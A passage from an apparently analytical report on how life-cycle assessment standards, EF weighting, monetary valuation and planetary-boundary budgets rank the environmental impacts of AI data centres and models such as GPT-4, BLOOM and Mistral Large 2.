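The ban is narrow, however. A company may weight categories for its own decisions, and a combined score for AI worldwide, such as Green IT's, does not compare competing products. ISO 14044 is not meant for contracts or regulation either, so a ministry that weights impacts in a tender does not breach it. ISO does not reject weighting as such, and its separate technical specification, ISO/TS 14074 (ISO, 2022), gives requirements and guidelines for normalisation and weighting in any LCA.

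French researchers working with ADEME took a cautious position in the GPU study. Lees-Perasso and colleagues write that normalisation and weighting make results easier to interpret, but that no scientific consensus exists on a robust way of doing either. They therefore used the two steps only to select indicators, and they warn readers not to treat the result as a ranking of impacts. Their selection kept six of the 16 categories:

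- climate change;
- fine particles;
- ionising radiation;
- fossil fuel depletion;
- mineral and metal depletion;
- freshwater ecotoxicity.

They also added three totals outside the EF method: the mass of waste, primary energy and the mass of raw materials.

The selection left out water use, which appears on most short lists for AI, probably in part because the study covers only the graphics card and excludes the cooling equipment around it. Ionising radiation probably made the list because the study assumes the cards run on French electricity. The same procedure might pick different categories for a whole data centre in Arizona.

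### The digital sector's own rules

ISO 14044 applies to any product, so it doesn't specify which parts of a data centre an assessor must count. The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the United Nations agency for telecommunications, gives more specific rules for digital technology in Recommendation L.1410, which sorts the life cycle into stages that an assessor must, should or may include. The current version is *Methodology for environmental life cycle assessments of information and communication technology goods* (2024), and ETSI publishes a technically equivalent text as ES 203 199.

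| Stage | Equipment, such as a server | Service, such as a chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Extracting and processing raw materials | Mandatory | Mandatory |
| Making parts and assembling equipment | Mandatory | Mandatory |
| Manufacturer's support activities, such as development and sales | Recommended | Recommended |
| Making power and cooling equipment | Mandatory if part of the system studied | Mandatory |
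| Constructing the site | Mandatory if part of the system studied | Recommended |
| Running the digital equipment | Mandatory | Mandatory |
| Running power and cooling equipment | Mandatory if part of the system studied | Mandatory |
| Operator's support activities | Optional | Recommended |
| Preparing equipment for reuse | Mandatory | Recommended |
| Dismantling, recycling and other disposal | Mandatory | Mandatory |

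The last column matters most for AI. An assessment of a graphics card can cover the card alone, but an assessment of a chatbot has to include the cooling and power equipment too. Lees-Perasso and colleagues say this of their own results, warning that a study of training or using a model could not leave out the rest of the data centre.

L.1410 covers life-cycle stages in detail, but the only impact category it makes mandatory is climate change, because LCA specialists have not agreed on methods for the others. ETSI still recommends a broad approach, stating that no single category can capture a product's environmental impact. Assessors choose which other categories to include, and must disclose and justify their choice. A study that reports only carbon can therefore comply with L.1410, although it could not support a public claim under ISO 14044 that one chatbot is greener than another.

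L.1410 also requires assessors to include a disclaimer with their results saying that readers can't compare them with another LCA unless all assumptions and modelling choices are equal. It supports comparisons only when the same person or organisation carries out both assessments with the same software and databases, and an outside reviewer must check any published comparison. These conditions rule out comparing Mistral AI's figures with a competitor's.

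France has gone further with product category rules, which specify how to assess one type of product so that suppliers' results are comparable. The general rules for digital services, the *Référentiel méthodologique d'évaluation environnementale des services numériques* (2023), set out how to calculate the indicators for consumer environmental labels. ADEME's *Product Category Rule (PCR) for cloud services and data centre IT hosting* (2023) adapts these general rules to data centres. The agency tested the data centre rules with companies including Amazon's cloud division, OVHcloud and Scaleway, then revised them in the *Référentiel par catégorie de produit (RCP) des services d'hébergement informatique* (2025).

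The revised rules define seven functional units, including one kilowatt of computing power hosted for a year, one hour of a processor core and one virtual server. For hosting, assessors must count the construction of the building, which L.1410 recommends but does not require for networks and services. Assessors take their impact indicators from the general rules, and ADEME also recommends reporting PUE, WUE and the shares of reused heat and renewable energy.

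Assessors rate the quality of each figure they collect as high if it comes from a reliable source such as an invoice or an equipment inventory, medium if they had to make assumptions, and low if it is a rough estimate or an average. The final study gives the percentage of data in each class. Operators are not allowed to publish partial results. While a new site fills up, they may use forecasts for up to two years for a building and six months for a service in an existing one, but they must disclose this.

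None of the seven units is a training run or a chatbot's answer, so an AI provider would have to build its assessment from the units for servers, storage and networks. It would also need its own rule for dividing the total among its models and users.

### Turning sixteen results into a decision

A buyer choosing between two suppliers may find that each is better in some categories. If the categories were independent and each supplier were equally likely to be ahead in any of them, one supplier would win all 16 only once in 32,768 comparisons. In practice categories move together, because many depend on how much electricity the servers use and how the grid generates it. If the 16 moved in three independent groups, one supplier would win every category in a quarter of comparisons. In the other three quarters, the buyer would face a trade-off with no instruction on how to settle it.

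Defenders of short lists also object that a level III toxicity result looks as reliable as the level I carbon result beside it. The European Environmental Bureau (EEB, 2026), a federation of environmental groups, calls the methods for toxicity and resource depletion comparatively basic. It adds that the EF categories give little or no coverage to biodiversity loss and microplastic pollution, so the "full set" is incomplete as well as uneven in quality.

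Practitioners deal with the length of the table by calculating all 16 categories and then discussing only those that matter. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre (JRC, 2018) presents weighting as a way of identifying the most relevant categories, life cycle stages and processes, much as Lees-Perasso and colleagues used it. This reintroduces value choices, because the weights determine which categories drop out. The harm is small if the assessor publishes the other results in an annex, where a buyer in a dry region could look up a water figure that the screening removed, whereas a short list chosen in advance provides no results for the categories it omits.

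Labels partly address the objection about precision. An assessor can print the EF level, which rates the impact model, beside each result and the French quality rating beside the data behind it. Both labels are useful because a model and its data can differ in quality. Neither gives a margin of error, though, so a buyer still can't tell from them whether a 20% difference in toxicity is real.

A buyer can sometimes narrow the options without weighting the impact categories, by checking for dominance. One option dominates another if it is no worse in any category and better in at least one. The table gives invented results for a million chatbot answers from three suppliers, using four categories to represent the full set.

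| Category | Level | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Climate change (kg CO2 eq) | I | 1,000 | 400 | 450 |
| Fine particles (millionths of a disease case) | I | 20 | 8 | 9 |
| Water use (m³ world eq) | III | 54 | 45 | 20 |
| Minerals (g Sb eq) | III | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.42 |

Supplier B beats A in every category, so the buyer can drop A whatever the weights. B and C are harder to separate. Their mineral results differ by 5%, which is far too little to rely on given how much mineral estimates vary. ETSI warns against declaring a winner, or a tie, from small differences in poor data. In the other categories, B produces about 11% less carbon and particulate pollution, while C uses less than half as much water. The buyer has to decide whether saving 25 cubic metres of scarcity-weighted water is worth emitting another 50 kg of CO2 equivalent. That is a value judgement, as choosing weights would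 be, but the buyer makes it knowingly, with both suppliers' results in view.

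## The case for one combined score

A buyer who picks supplier B over supplier C sets a rate of exchange between water and carbon, even if nobody works it out. Supporters of a combined score want people to fix the rate in advance and publish it, so that others can dispute it and the same rate applies to every supplier.

A combined score also helps designers and regulators. An engineer deciding on a server's cooling, memory and replacement date can't weigh 16 results for every combination. A regulator setting a maximum needs a single quantity to apply it to. France could require AI hosted on its territory to stay under a maximum score, as Bordage, Derreumaux and Alfonsi suggest in *Impacts environnementaux de l’intelligence artificielle dans le monde* (2025), their study for the association Green IT.

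A short list of impact categories also has weights, but they are unstated. *Development of a weighting approach for the Environmental Footprint* (Sala, Cerutti and Pant, 2018) reports a point made at a European Commission workshop in late 2015, that leaving a category out of a study gives it a weight of zero. On that view, a carbon footprint is a combined score in which climate change has a weight of 100%.

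### The formula

The EF method combines its 16 categories like this:

score = sum over all categories of (impact ÷ normalisation reference) × weight

The reference for each category is the world's impact in 2010 divided by the 6.9 billion people alive then. The weights add up to 100%, so a score of 1 equals an average person's yearly impact. The table gives the current values, with references from the Joint Research Centre and weights from Sala and colleagues. The last column is calculated from the other two.

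| Category | Reference per person | Weight | Carbon with the same score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Climate change | 7,550 kg CO2 eq | 21.06% | – |
| Fine particles | 0.000595 disease cases | 8.96% | 5,400 tonnes per case |
| Water use | 11,500 m³ world eq | 8.51% | 0.27 kg per m³ |
| Fossil fuel depletion | 65,000 MJ | 8.32% | 0.046 kg per MJ |
| Mineral and metal depletion | 0.0636 kg Sb eq | 7.55% | 43 kg per gram |

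For supplier B, climate change contributes 400 ÷ 7,550 × 0.2106, or 0.0112. Adding particles, water and minerals brings B to 0.0132 and C to 0.0146, so B has the better score by about a tenth. C's water saving makes little difference, because 25 m³ of water adds as much to the score as 6.6 kg of carbon, and C emits 50 kg more than B.

### Where the references and weights come from

To calculate a reference, the JRC multiplies the world's yearly emissions and resource use by the characterisation factors and adds up the results. Some figures existed only for the European Union, so researchers scaled them up to the world by economic output, according to the European Commission's *Normalisation, weighting, and integration* (2025), a working document for its technical advisers. If a world total is too low, the reference is too small and the category counts for too much in every score.

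Revisions to the method can also change the results. Between versions 3.0 and 3.1, the reference for non-cancer toxicity fell by 44% and the one for freshwater ecotoxicity rose by 33%, mostly because the characterisation factors behind them changed. When the JRC recalculated 2,752 datasets with the new factors, scores rose by only 2% on average, but a different category became the largest contributor in 171 of the datasets.

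The weights come from three groups, including 2,400 members of the public and 518 LCA experts, whom Sala and colleagues asked similar questions. The public sample had 400 people each from Germany, Italy, Spain, the United Kingdom, Poland and France. Respondents gave 100 points to whichever of human health, the natural environment and natural resources worried them most, and scored the other two against it. They then scored the impact categories within each of these three areas the same way. The public put human health first, while the experts put the natural environment first.

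The third group was specialists in impact assessment, 84 of whom returned a spreadsheet judging each impact on criteria such as how far it spreads, how long it lasts and whether it is reversible. Sala and colleagues gave the two surveys together half the weight and the specialists the other half. Climate change got 16.0% from the public, 17.5% from the LCA experts and 9.0% from the specialists, for a weighted average of 12.9%.

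They then multiplied each weight by a robustness factor between 0.1 and 1, which reflects the quality of the global data and of the impact model. The factor is 0.87 for climate change and 0.17 for each of the three toxicity categories. After the weights are rescaled to total 100%, climate change rises from 12.9% to 21.1%. Cancer-related toxicity, which the panels had ranked fifth of the 16 categories, drops from 6.8% to 2.1% and ends up fourteenth.

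Sala and colleagues also considered a gentler scale from 0.5 to 1. One chapter of their report recommends it so that assessors do not overlook poorly measured harms, but the final weights use the harsher scale. The gentler scale would raise the combined weight of the three toxicity categories from 6% to about 14%.

Sevenster (2018), a consultant who had followed the process, objected in *PEF weighed and found wanting* that the method mixes characterisation, distance to targets, panel opinion and uncertainty. The objection is fair. A low weight can mean that people care little about a harm or that scientists measure it badly, and a reader of the score can't tell which. For AI, this matters most with toxicity. Practitioners mostly want to keep the factors, however. When the Commission consulted its advisers in 2025, eight opposed removing them and two supported it.

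The Commission now calls the weights a reference, citing broad consensus behind them, but Sala and colleagues wrote that no consensus on weighting seemed achievable and that they were looking for a workable convention. For version 4.0 of the method, the Commission has proposed updating the 2010 data and adding weights for biodiversity and microplastics. It would also group the results under health, ecosystems and resources before combining them.

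### Green IT's score for AI worldwide

The Green IT study is the most ambitious use of a combined score for AI so far. Bordage and colleagues started from one server with eight Nvidia H100 GPUs, two CPUs, 32 memory modules and four solid-state drives, which together draw 6.76 kW. They assumed it runs all year at 67% of capacity on the world's average electricity mix, in a data centre with a PUE of 1.2. That comes to about 47,600 kWh a year.

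They estimated the number of servers from GPU sales over the three years before 2025, which gave 9,068,000 GPUs, or 1,133,500 servers. With storage and network switches, these use 55 TWh a year. For 2030 they assumed 61 million GPUs in 7,625,000 servers. They left out users' devices and the networks that connect them to data centres.

| Category | Share of score | 2025 | 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Climate change | 31% | 41 million t CO2 eq | 277 million t |
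| Fine particles | 18% | 1,870 deaths | 12,579 deaths |
| Freshwater eutrophication | 17% | 19,123 t P eq | 128,637 t |
| Fossil fuel depletion | 13% | 555 million GJ | 3,735 million GJ |
| Mineral and metal depletion | 9% | 376 t Sb eq | 2,528 t |

Ecotoxicity accounts for another 7%. The study's summary gives eutrophication as 18.3%, but that figure includes the small marine and land categories. Bordage and colleagues report cases of disease from fine particles as deaths. They say they normalised and weighted the results, but they did not use the EF references or weights. They divided each impact by one person's share of an estimated ecological limit and added the results, so every category has a weight of 1. The categories would have different shares in a standard EF score.

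The study concludes that impacts will grow almost sevenfold by 2030. All of that growth comes from the assumed number of servers, which is a sales forecast. The count rises 6.7-fold, and so does every row of the table, because the model is linear and assumes that a server in 2030 draws the same power, runs on the same 2021 electricity mix and lasts as long as a server in 2025. Bordage and colleagues compared their data centre floor space with a forecast by the property consultancy Knight Frank, in which space for AI grows only 2.7-fold over the same period.

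They also found their carbon total for 2030 close to the 255 million tonnes estimated by The Shift Project, a French think tank, but the totals are close largely because differences in the two studies' assumptions offset each other. The Shift Project expects 774 TWh of electricity use in 2030, more than twice Green IT's 368 TWh, but emissions of only about 310 g per kWh, against about 690 g. Pairing each study's electricity use with the other's emissions per kWh would put emissions from electricity at about 115 or 535 million tonnes.

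The three-year server life comes from a press report about an unnamed Google architect, who expected one to three years, whereas Schneider and colleagues assumed six for Google's own chips. The difference matters little for carbon, because manufacturing causes 8% of the total and spreading it over six years would cut the total by about 4%. Manufacturing accounts for less than half of the mineral depletion, whereas Falk and colleagues put it at 85% for BLOOM, probably because the two studies use different data on the metals needed to supply each kWh.

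Location has a larger effect. The score would fall by 57% if all the servers ran on French electricity, and by 23% if they ran on American electricity. In the French case, ionising radiation would rise more than sixfold. Fossil fuel depletion would also rise, by 22%, because the EF method counts uranium among the fuels. The large falls in carbon, particles and eutrophication would outweigh both increases.

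### Money as the common scale

Economists can also put harms on one scale by pricing them. They may use market prices, ask people in surveys what they would pay, or infer a value from related prices, such as the difference in house prices between polluted and clean districts. The best-known price is the social cost of carbon, an estimate of the economic damage from one more tonne of carbon dioxide. For air pollution, economists estimate how many extra deaths it causes and multiply by a value per death, based on how much people value reducing their risk of dying.

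Muller (2026), in *Measuring the Impact of Data Centers in the United States Economy*, applied this to about 2,800 American data centres. He estimated that they used 250 TWh of electricity in 2025 and worked out the pollution from the grids that supply them. He then used a model to estimate the damage from the air pollution, and priced the greenhouse gases at the social cost of carbon. The total is about $25 billion a year, or roughly 10 cents per kWh, with a range of $10 billion to $33 billion. AI accounts for $3.7 billion of it, according to TechBriefly's *Data center pollution costs could hit 25 billion as energy needs soar* (2026).

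The physical counts behind such prices come from studies like one by researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, which Edwards (2026) describes in *Data centers linked to hundreds of premature US deaths*. The researchers attributed 650 premature deaths in 2023 to the electricity that American data centres used, 513 from fine particles and 137 from ozone. If each death is valued at $10 million, a round figure assumed here only for illustration, the total cost is $6.5 billion.

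A price in dollars has an advantage over EF points, because a buyer can add 10 cents per kWh to a supplier's bid, and a government can compare the damage with the benefits. Muller makes this comparison, which he calls preliminary, and finds the damage from AI's energy use small relative to its potential productivity gains. But the people who gain are often not those who breathe the pollution. Han, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Health-Informed Computing*, projected that health costs from American data centres would exceed $20 billion in 2028, and estimated that households in the worst-affected counties could bear about seven times the national average.

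Monetary methods also cover fewer harms. Muller's total includes greenhouse gases and air pollution but leaves out water, minerals and e-waste. Sala and colleagues rated monetary methods poorly on coverage, which is one reason the EF method relies on panels. Where monetary methods and the EF score cover the same harms, their weights can differ widely. At $200 per tonne of CO2 equivalent and $10 million per death, one death counts as much as 50,000 tonnes. In the EF score, a case of disease from fine particles counts as much as 5,400 tonnes.

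### When one saving cancels another

The main objection to any weighted sum is that a large enough saving in one category can offset any amount of harm in another. In the earlier cooling example, evaporative cooling saved 80 tonnes of carbon and used 1,500 m³ more water on site. Suppose the data centre is in one of the driest places on Earth, where the EF water model multiplies each cubic metre by 100, its highest factor. The extra water then counts as 150,000 m³, which scores the same as 40 tonnes of carbon. Evaporative cooling still gets the better score, although the carbon saving does not replace the water lost to the town that shares the aquifer.

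Defenders reply that every choice between imperfect options trades one harm for another, even when the buyer has studied all 16 results. The formula at least makes the exchange rate visible. Anyone who thinks a cubic metre of water should count for more than 0.27 kg of carbon can change the rate and recalculate, which nobody can do with a buyer's private judgement.

This is a good argument for stating weights, but it does not justify the particular rates in the EF set. Survey respondents said how much each problem worried them, and the formula uses their answers as rates of exchange. Nobody asked them whether they would give up a cubic metre of water to avoid 270 g of carbon. Sala and colleagues acknowledged this problem and said their approach was acceptable only if respondents and users understood it. The public survey also covered only six European countries, though much of the mining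 and informal scrap work takes place elsewhere.

Sala and colleagues considered an alternative called outranking, which compares options in pairs and uses weights only to judge which categories matter more. B beats C on climate, particles and minerals, which together carry 38% of the weight, and loses on water, which carries 8.5%, so B would outrank C. The buyer can add a veto, for example that no option can outrank another if it is more than twice as bad in any category. B uses 2.25 times as much water as C, so this veto would leave the two unranked. Sala and colleagues saw methodological advantages in outranking but chose the weighted sum, partly because it was more feasible with the information they had.

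A simpler remedy is to rule out unacceptable options first and use the score to rank the rest. In the dry town, a cap on water use would exclude evaporative cooling however much carbon it saved, though someone would still have to decide where to set the cap.

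## The case for comparing impacts with ecological limits

Some LCA researchers want to base such caps on ecological limits and set one for every impact category. Bjørn and Hauschild (2015), in *Introducing carrying capacity based normalisation in LCA*, argued that LCA scores had little or no link to what ecosystems can bear. They proposed dividing each impact by a carrying capacity, the most pressure a natural system can take without damage that is hard or impossible to reverse.

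Their objection applies to the EF score, which compares impacts with the world's pollution in 2010, whether or not the planet can sustain that level. If the world doubled its emissions and the JRC updated the reference to match, the climate part of every AI system's score would halve, although no system had become cleaner. A score based on an ecological limit would stay the same, because the limit does not depend on how much the world emits.

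Limits also apply to totals, so an operator can't meet them by improving a rate such as SCI while its emissions grow. *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026) makes this argument for adding absolute budgets for energy, emissions or water to efficiency targets, where climate or local conditions require them. Graphics cards show why efficiency may not be enough. *The Rising Unsustainability of AI Graphics Cards Production* (Morand, Névéol and Ligozat, 2026) examined 174 Nvidia workstation cards released between 2013 and 2024. Computing per unit of energy rose exponentially, yet the power each card draws still rose slightly.

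### From nine boundaries to yearly budgets

Most researchers start from the planetary boundaries, a set of limits on nine Earth-system processes that Johan Rockström and colleagues first proposed. The processes are climate change, biosphere integrity, ozone depletion, ocean acidification, nitrogen and phosphorus flows, land-system change, freshwater use, aerosols, and "novel entities" such as synthetic chemicals. Each boundary has its own measure. The climate boundary is a carbon dioxide concentration of 350 parts per million (ppm), and the land boundary is measured by the share of original forest still standing. An assessor can't compare a training run's kilograms of emissions with either of them.

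*Environmental sustainability of European production and consumption assessed against planetary boundaries* (Sala, Crenna and colleagues at the Joint Research Centre, 2020) therefore sets a yearly budget in LCA units for each of the 16 EF categories. The table shows six of these budgets per person, based on the 2023 world population of 8.01 billion.

| Category | World budget per year | Budget per person | Where the limit comes from |
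|---|---|---|---|
| Climate change | 6.81 × 10^12 kg CO2 eq | 850 kg | Warming of 2 °C |
| Fine particles | 516,000 disease cases | 0.000064 cases | Tolerated burden of disease |
| Human toxicity, cancer | 962,000 CTUh | 0.00012 CTUh | Tolerated burden of disease |
| Water use | 1.82 × 10^14 m³ world eq | 22,700 m³ | Freshwater limit, converted to scarcity-weighted units |
| Fossil fuel depletion | 2.24 × 10^14 MJ | 28,000 MJ | Half of the world's use |
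| Mineral and metal depletion | 2.19 × 10^8 kg Sb eq | 0.0273 kg | Half of the world's use |

For BLOOM's climate impact, the calculation goes as follows:

1. Divide the world budget by the population: 6.81 × 10^12 kg ÷ 8.01 × 10^9 people = 850 kg per person.
2. Add up the model's emissions. The cards' manufacture, transport and disposal account for 5.8 tonnes and their electricity for 38.9 tonnes, which makes 44.7 tonnes.
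3. Divide the emissions by the budget: 44,700 ÷ 850 = 53 people.

The budget per person shrinks as the population grows. Sala and colleagues divided the global budgets by the 6.9 billion people alive in 2010 and got 985 kg of CO2 equivalent and 0.0318 kg of antimony equivalent per person. With 8.06 billion people, the figures would be 845 kg and 0.0272 kg. Anyone comparing two studies should check which population each one used.

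### GPT-4 and BLOOM in people's budgets

Falk and colleagues applied these budgets to BLOOM and to GPT-4, which they modelled as 57 million GPU-hours on A100 cards in Iowa. The second column below gives their results for GPT-4. The third uses the EF references to convert the same impacts into the approximate number of average people who would have caused them in a year, based on 2010 figures.

| Category | Budgets of this many people | Actual impacts of this many average people |
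|---|---|---|
| Climate change | 11,522 | 1,300 |
| Fossil fuel depletion | 3,943 | 1,700 |
| Fine particles | 2,884 | 310 |
| Mineral and metal depletion | 678 | 290 |

GPT-4's largest impact in the table is fossil fuel depletion when impacts are measured against the world as it was in 2010, but climate change, by a factor of nearly three, when they are measured against ecological limits. The ranking changes because the world exceeds its climate budget by much more than its fossil fuel budget. Falk and colleagues also estimate that GPT-4's freshwater ecotoxicity equals the budgets of 1,421 people and its cancer-related toxicity the budgets of 708.

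BLOOM's largest result is fossil fuel depletion, which equals the budgets of nearly 200 people because the category includes the uranium used to generate its French electricity. Falk and colleagues write that 11 of BLOOM's 15 categories exceed the budgets of 100 people, but in their results only fossil fuel depletion clearly does. Scaling GPT-4's manufacturing impacts by GPU-hours puts BLOOM at about 13 people's budgets for cancer-related toxicity and 11 for minerals. Falk and colleagues may have meant the budget of one person.

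The results depend on the accuracy of the underlying assessment. GPT-4's mineral use takes up the budgets of 678 people, which corresponds to about 18.5 kg of antimony equivalent. In 2025, Morand and colleagues estimated 300 kg for the same model, which would use up the budgets of about 11,000 people, almost as many as its climate impact does.

### What share may AI claim?

Falk and colleagues say their results do not show whether training a model is compatible with the planet's limits. Training GPT-4 used up the annual climate budgets of 11,522 people, but people also need to eat, travel and heat their homes, so nobody could devote a whole budget to a language model. On the other hand, if 10 million people used the model, each person's share of the training emissions would be about 1 kg, or 0.1% of one year's budget.

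The same total can also look large or small depending on the comparison. Morand and colleagues estimate that making the AI cards Nvidia sold in the year to September 2024 emitted 698,000 tonnes of CO2 equivalent, with a range of 430,000 to 1,074,000. They equate this to the climate budgets of 708,000 people, roughly the population of Copenhagen. That figure uses the 2010 world population, and the 2023 population would give about 820,000 people. The same emissions are 0.01% of the world's climate budget.

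To judge whether AI stays within the budget, an assessor has to decide how much of it to allot to AI. Some possible rules can be tried out on Green IT's estimate of 41 million tonnes for AI servers worldwide in 2025. The economic share and the 1% slice in this table are assumptions for illustration.

| Sharing rule | AI's climate budget | AI's emissions in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Every activity keeps its present proportion of emissions | 5.4 million tonnes | 7.7 times the budget |
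| Each activity gets its share of economic output, assumed to be 0.5% for AI | 34 million tonnes | 1.2 times the budget |
| AI gets 1% of every person's budget | 68 million tonnes | 0.6 times the budget |

Keeping present proportions is the simplest rule, and Sala and colleagues use it to illustrate a target for food. Food accounts for about 3.4 tonnes a year, or 35%, of an average EU citizen's carbon footprint. It would therefore keep 35% of the 985 kg budget, or about 350 kg, a cut of 90%. The rule is hard on new industries because an industry's budget depends on how much it was emitting when the proportions were fixed. If governments had fixed them before the AI boom, AI would have received almost nothing.

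Sharing by economic output lets a growing industry claim more, but it also gives the largest budgets to whatever rich customers spend the most on. A 1% share treats everyone alike, and a user can check it. It allows each person 8.5 kg of CO2e a year, which covers about 20 answers a day at Mistral AI's 1.14 g per answer, excluding training. But the 1% figure has no basis in ecology, so a government or a public vote would have to set the share.

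Dividing the global budget among countries raises similar questions. Sala and colleagues gave every person an equal share, which is the most common choice, but they also list other principles, such as responsibility, capacity to pay and a right to development. The EU had less than 10% of the world's population in 2010, but the climate impact of its consumption took up more than 90% of the global budget. A rule that favoured poorer countries would give European and American data centres a smaller budget than equal shares per person would. Sala and colleagues cite an industrial case study in which the sharing rule was the largest source of uncertainty.

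The 277 million tonnes that Green IT forecasts for 2030 would exceed every budget in the table and amount to 4% of the world total. If the forecast is roughly right, the choice of rule would affect only how much AI's footprint has to shrink.

### Where the limits are weak

The climate limit has the firmest scientific basis, but its size depends on the target. Atmospheric carbon dioxide passed the 350 ppm boundary in 1988, according to *Social shortfall and ecological overshoot* (Fanning, 2021). *The Planetary Accounting Framework* (2018) concludes that a yearly quota derived from that boundary must be negative, so people would have to remove more carbon dioxide than they emit. The quota of 850 kg per person exists only because Bjørn and Hauschild, and later Sala and colleagues, used 2 °C of warming as the threshold. Under the stricter 350 ppm boundary, no AI system with net emissions would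 stay within the limit.

Minerals are not among the nine planetary boundaries. Sala and colleagues set the limit for minerals at half the world's use in the reference year, following proposals to cut material consumption by 50%, and did the same for fossil fuels. They call this approach more normative than the others. It also brings back the problem that limits were supposed to solve, because if the world had mined twice as much that year, the limit would be twice as high.

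The version of the framework that Sala and colleagues used sets no limit for novel entities, the boundary that would naturally cover toxicity. For human toxicity they instead used a tolerable loss of health of 0.0016 disability-adjusted life years per person per year, or about 14 hours of healthy life. That figure comes from a World Health Organization guideline for fine particles in the air. They applied the same 14 hours separately to particles, cancer-related toxicity, other human toxicity and ionising radiation. The figure of 708 people for GPT-4's cancer-related toxicity is therefore based on a limit taken from an air pollution guideline.

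Even for particles, the conversion is uncertain. Sala and colleagues tried three alternative calculations, which gave world budgets ranging from 9 to 3.1 million disease cases a year. They describe the two lowest budgets as worst cases because both assume that people inhale every kilogram emitted. The highest is six times the budget they adopted. Using it would reduce GPT-4's particle result from 2,884 people to about 480, below the results for minerals and cancer-related toxicity.

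Converting a boundary can also hide the fact that it has been exceeded. People fix about 150 million tonnes of nitrogen a year, well over the boundary of 62 million, but the world's marine eutrophication is only two thirds of the converted budget. Sala and colleagues suspect gaps in the emissions data. Other researchers have converted the boundaries differently, and Desing and colleagues, in *Ecological Resource Availability*, draw on seven existing methods for their own version.

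Water shows the problem of scale most clearly. The world uses less than half of the converted water budget, while it exceeds the climate budget almost eightfold. In the dry-town example, evaporative cooling saved the data centre 80 tonnes of carbon but used 1,500 m³ more water. Even after multiplying by 100 for scarcity, the extra water equals the yearly water budgets of about 7 people, while the carbon saving equals the yearly climate budgets of 94. The water counted as much as 40 tonnes of carbon under the EF score, but only as much as 5.6 tonnes when compared with global limits. The global comparison would thus favour evaporative cooling even more strongly, although the town's aquifer may be running dry.

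The planetary boundaries framework also has a separate limit for each river basin, starting at withdrawals of 30% of the mean monthly flow. An assessor trying to protect the town would need that limit and local flow data, not the global budget. Sala and colleagues themselves question how representative such comparisons are for anything except truly global impacts, such as climate change and ozone depletion.

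### Boundaries as a policy aim

Public bodies have so far used planetary boundaries mostly to describe the problem or the goal. The European Environment Agency's *Is Europe living within the limits of our planet?* (2020), written with the Swiss environment office, compared Europe's footprints with the boundaries. *Generative AI* (2026), from the French telecoms regulator Arcep, sets out nine measures meant to make AI development compatible with them.

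Under the nine measures, public authorities would collect and publish environmental data on AI, and assessors would use standard international methods. Some would write ecodesign into European rules for AI providers, attach environmental conditions to innovation grants and public purchasing, and require more transparency from chip suppliers and the main model providers. Others concern keeping AI services open and coordinating where data centres are located. As listed in the executive summary, none of the measures sets a numerical budget or specifies what share of the boundaries AI may use.

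A government could adopt every measure and still see AI's emissions grow, because most of the measures improve information or efficiency. But the emphasis on data is reasonable. Arcep reports that no environmental information is available for 84% of AI models, and a regulator with so little data could not tell whether the industry had exceeded a budget.

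## How far the answer depends on the weights

The impacts of the same AI system can rank differently under ecological limits than under the EF score. Mistral AI's totals for Large 2 are a convenient test because there are only three: 20,400 tonnes of CO2 equivalent, 281,000 m³ of water and 660 kg of antimony equivalent.

### Large 2 under each scheme

Lees-Perasso and colleagues put one person's yearly budget at 845 kg of CO2 equivalent and 0.0272 kg of antimony equivalent. Large 2's carbon impact therefore uses up the yearly budgets of about 24,100 people (20,400,000 ÷ 845) and its mineral impact those of about 24,300 (660 ÷ 0.0272), so the two count almost equally.

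The result is different with the EF references. *Updated characterisation and normalisation factors for the Environmental Footprint 3.1 method* (Andreasi Bassi, Biganzoli and colleagues, 2023) gives these as 7,550 kg per person for climate and 0.0636 kg per person for minerals. Measured against them, Large 2 caused as much warming as 2,700 average people and as much mineral depletion as 10,400. The official weights of 21.06% for climate and 7.55% for minerals narrow the gap, but minerals still score 38% more than carbon.

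| Scheme | Carbon | Minerals | Water, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ecological limits (people's yearly budgets) | 24,100 | 24,300 | 1,240 |
| EF references (average people's yearly impacts) | 2,700 | 10,400 | 2,440 |
| EF references and weights (score) | 570 | 780 | 210 |

Dividing by the limits ranks impacts exactly as if the assessor had divided by the EF references and then given climate a weight of 7.7 and minerals a weight of 2, because the world emits about 7.7 times its climate budget and uses twice its mineral budget. This allows a direct comparison of the weight sets, with climate set at 1 in each. Sala and colleagues report that the Commission's pilot studies used the equal weights in the last row.

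| Weight set | Climate | Minerals | Water |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ecological limits | 1 | 0.26 | 0.06 |
| Official EF weights | 1 | 0.36 | 0.40 |
| EF weights before the robustness factors | 1 | 0.52 | 0.75 |
| Equal weights | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Large 2's carbon and mineral impacts score equally when minerals get 0.26 times the weight of climate, which is the ratio in the weights based on ecological limits. Minerals score higher under the other three sets of weights, by almost four to one under equal weights. Of the schemes considered so far, only a plain carbon footprint, which gives minerals no weight, puts carbon clearly first.

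The order matters because cleaner electricity would do little to reduce mineral depletion. In Mistral AI's breakdown, training and inference cause most of the emissions but only 29% of the depletion.

### Why water needs an upper bound

Both schemes need a scarcity-weighted water figure, and outsiders cannot convert Mistral AI's unweighted total without knowing where the data centres and power plants are. The weighted figure could be at most 28.1 million m³ world equivalent, if every litre came from a place with the highest scarcity factor, 100.

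Even then, water takes up the budgets of only 1,240 people, at 22,600 m³ each. That is about 5% of the carbon figure, compared with more than a third of the carbon score under the official EF weights. As in the dry town, water looks small against the limits because the world as a whole is well within its water budget. Locally the amount could matter a great deal: at 150 litres per person per day, 281,000 m³ would supply the households of a town of 5,100 people for a year.

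### Whether the antimony figures match

The mineral comparison works only if all three sources count metals in the same way. Both schemes use the factors in *Abiotic resource depletion in LCA*, a 2002 report that measures scarcity against the total amount of each element in the Earth's crust, oceans and atmosphere. Under these factors, a kilogram of gold counts as 52 kg of antimony equivalent and a kilogram of copper as 0.00137 kg. Mistral AI's footnote describes the same kind of indicator but gives 2.35 kg for gold and a copper factor about 8,500 times smaller than the report's. Mistral AI's factors also don't match those based on the report's two narrower estimates of reserves.

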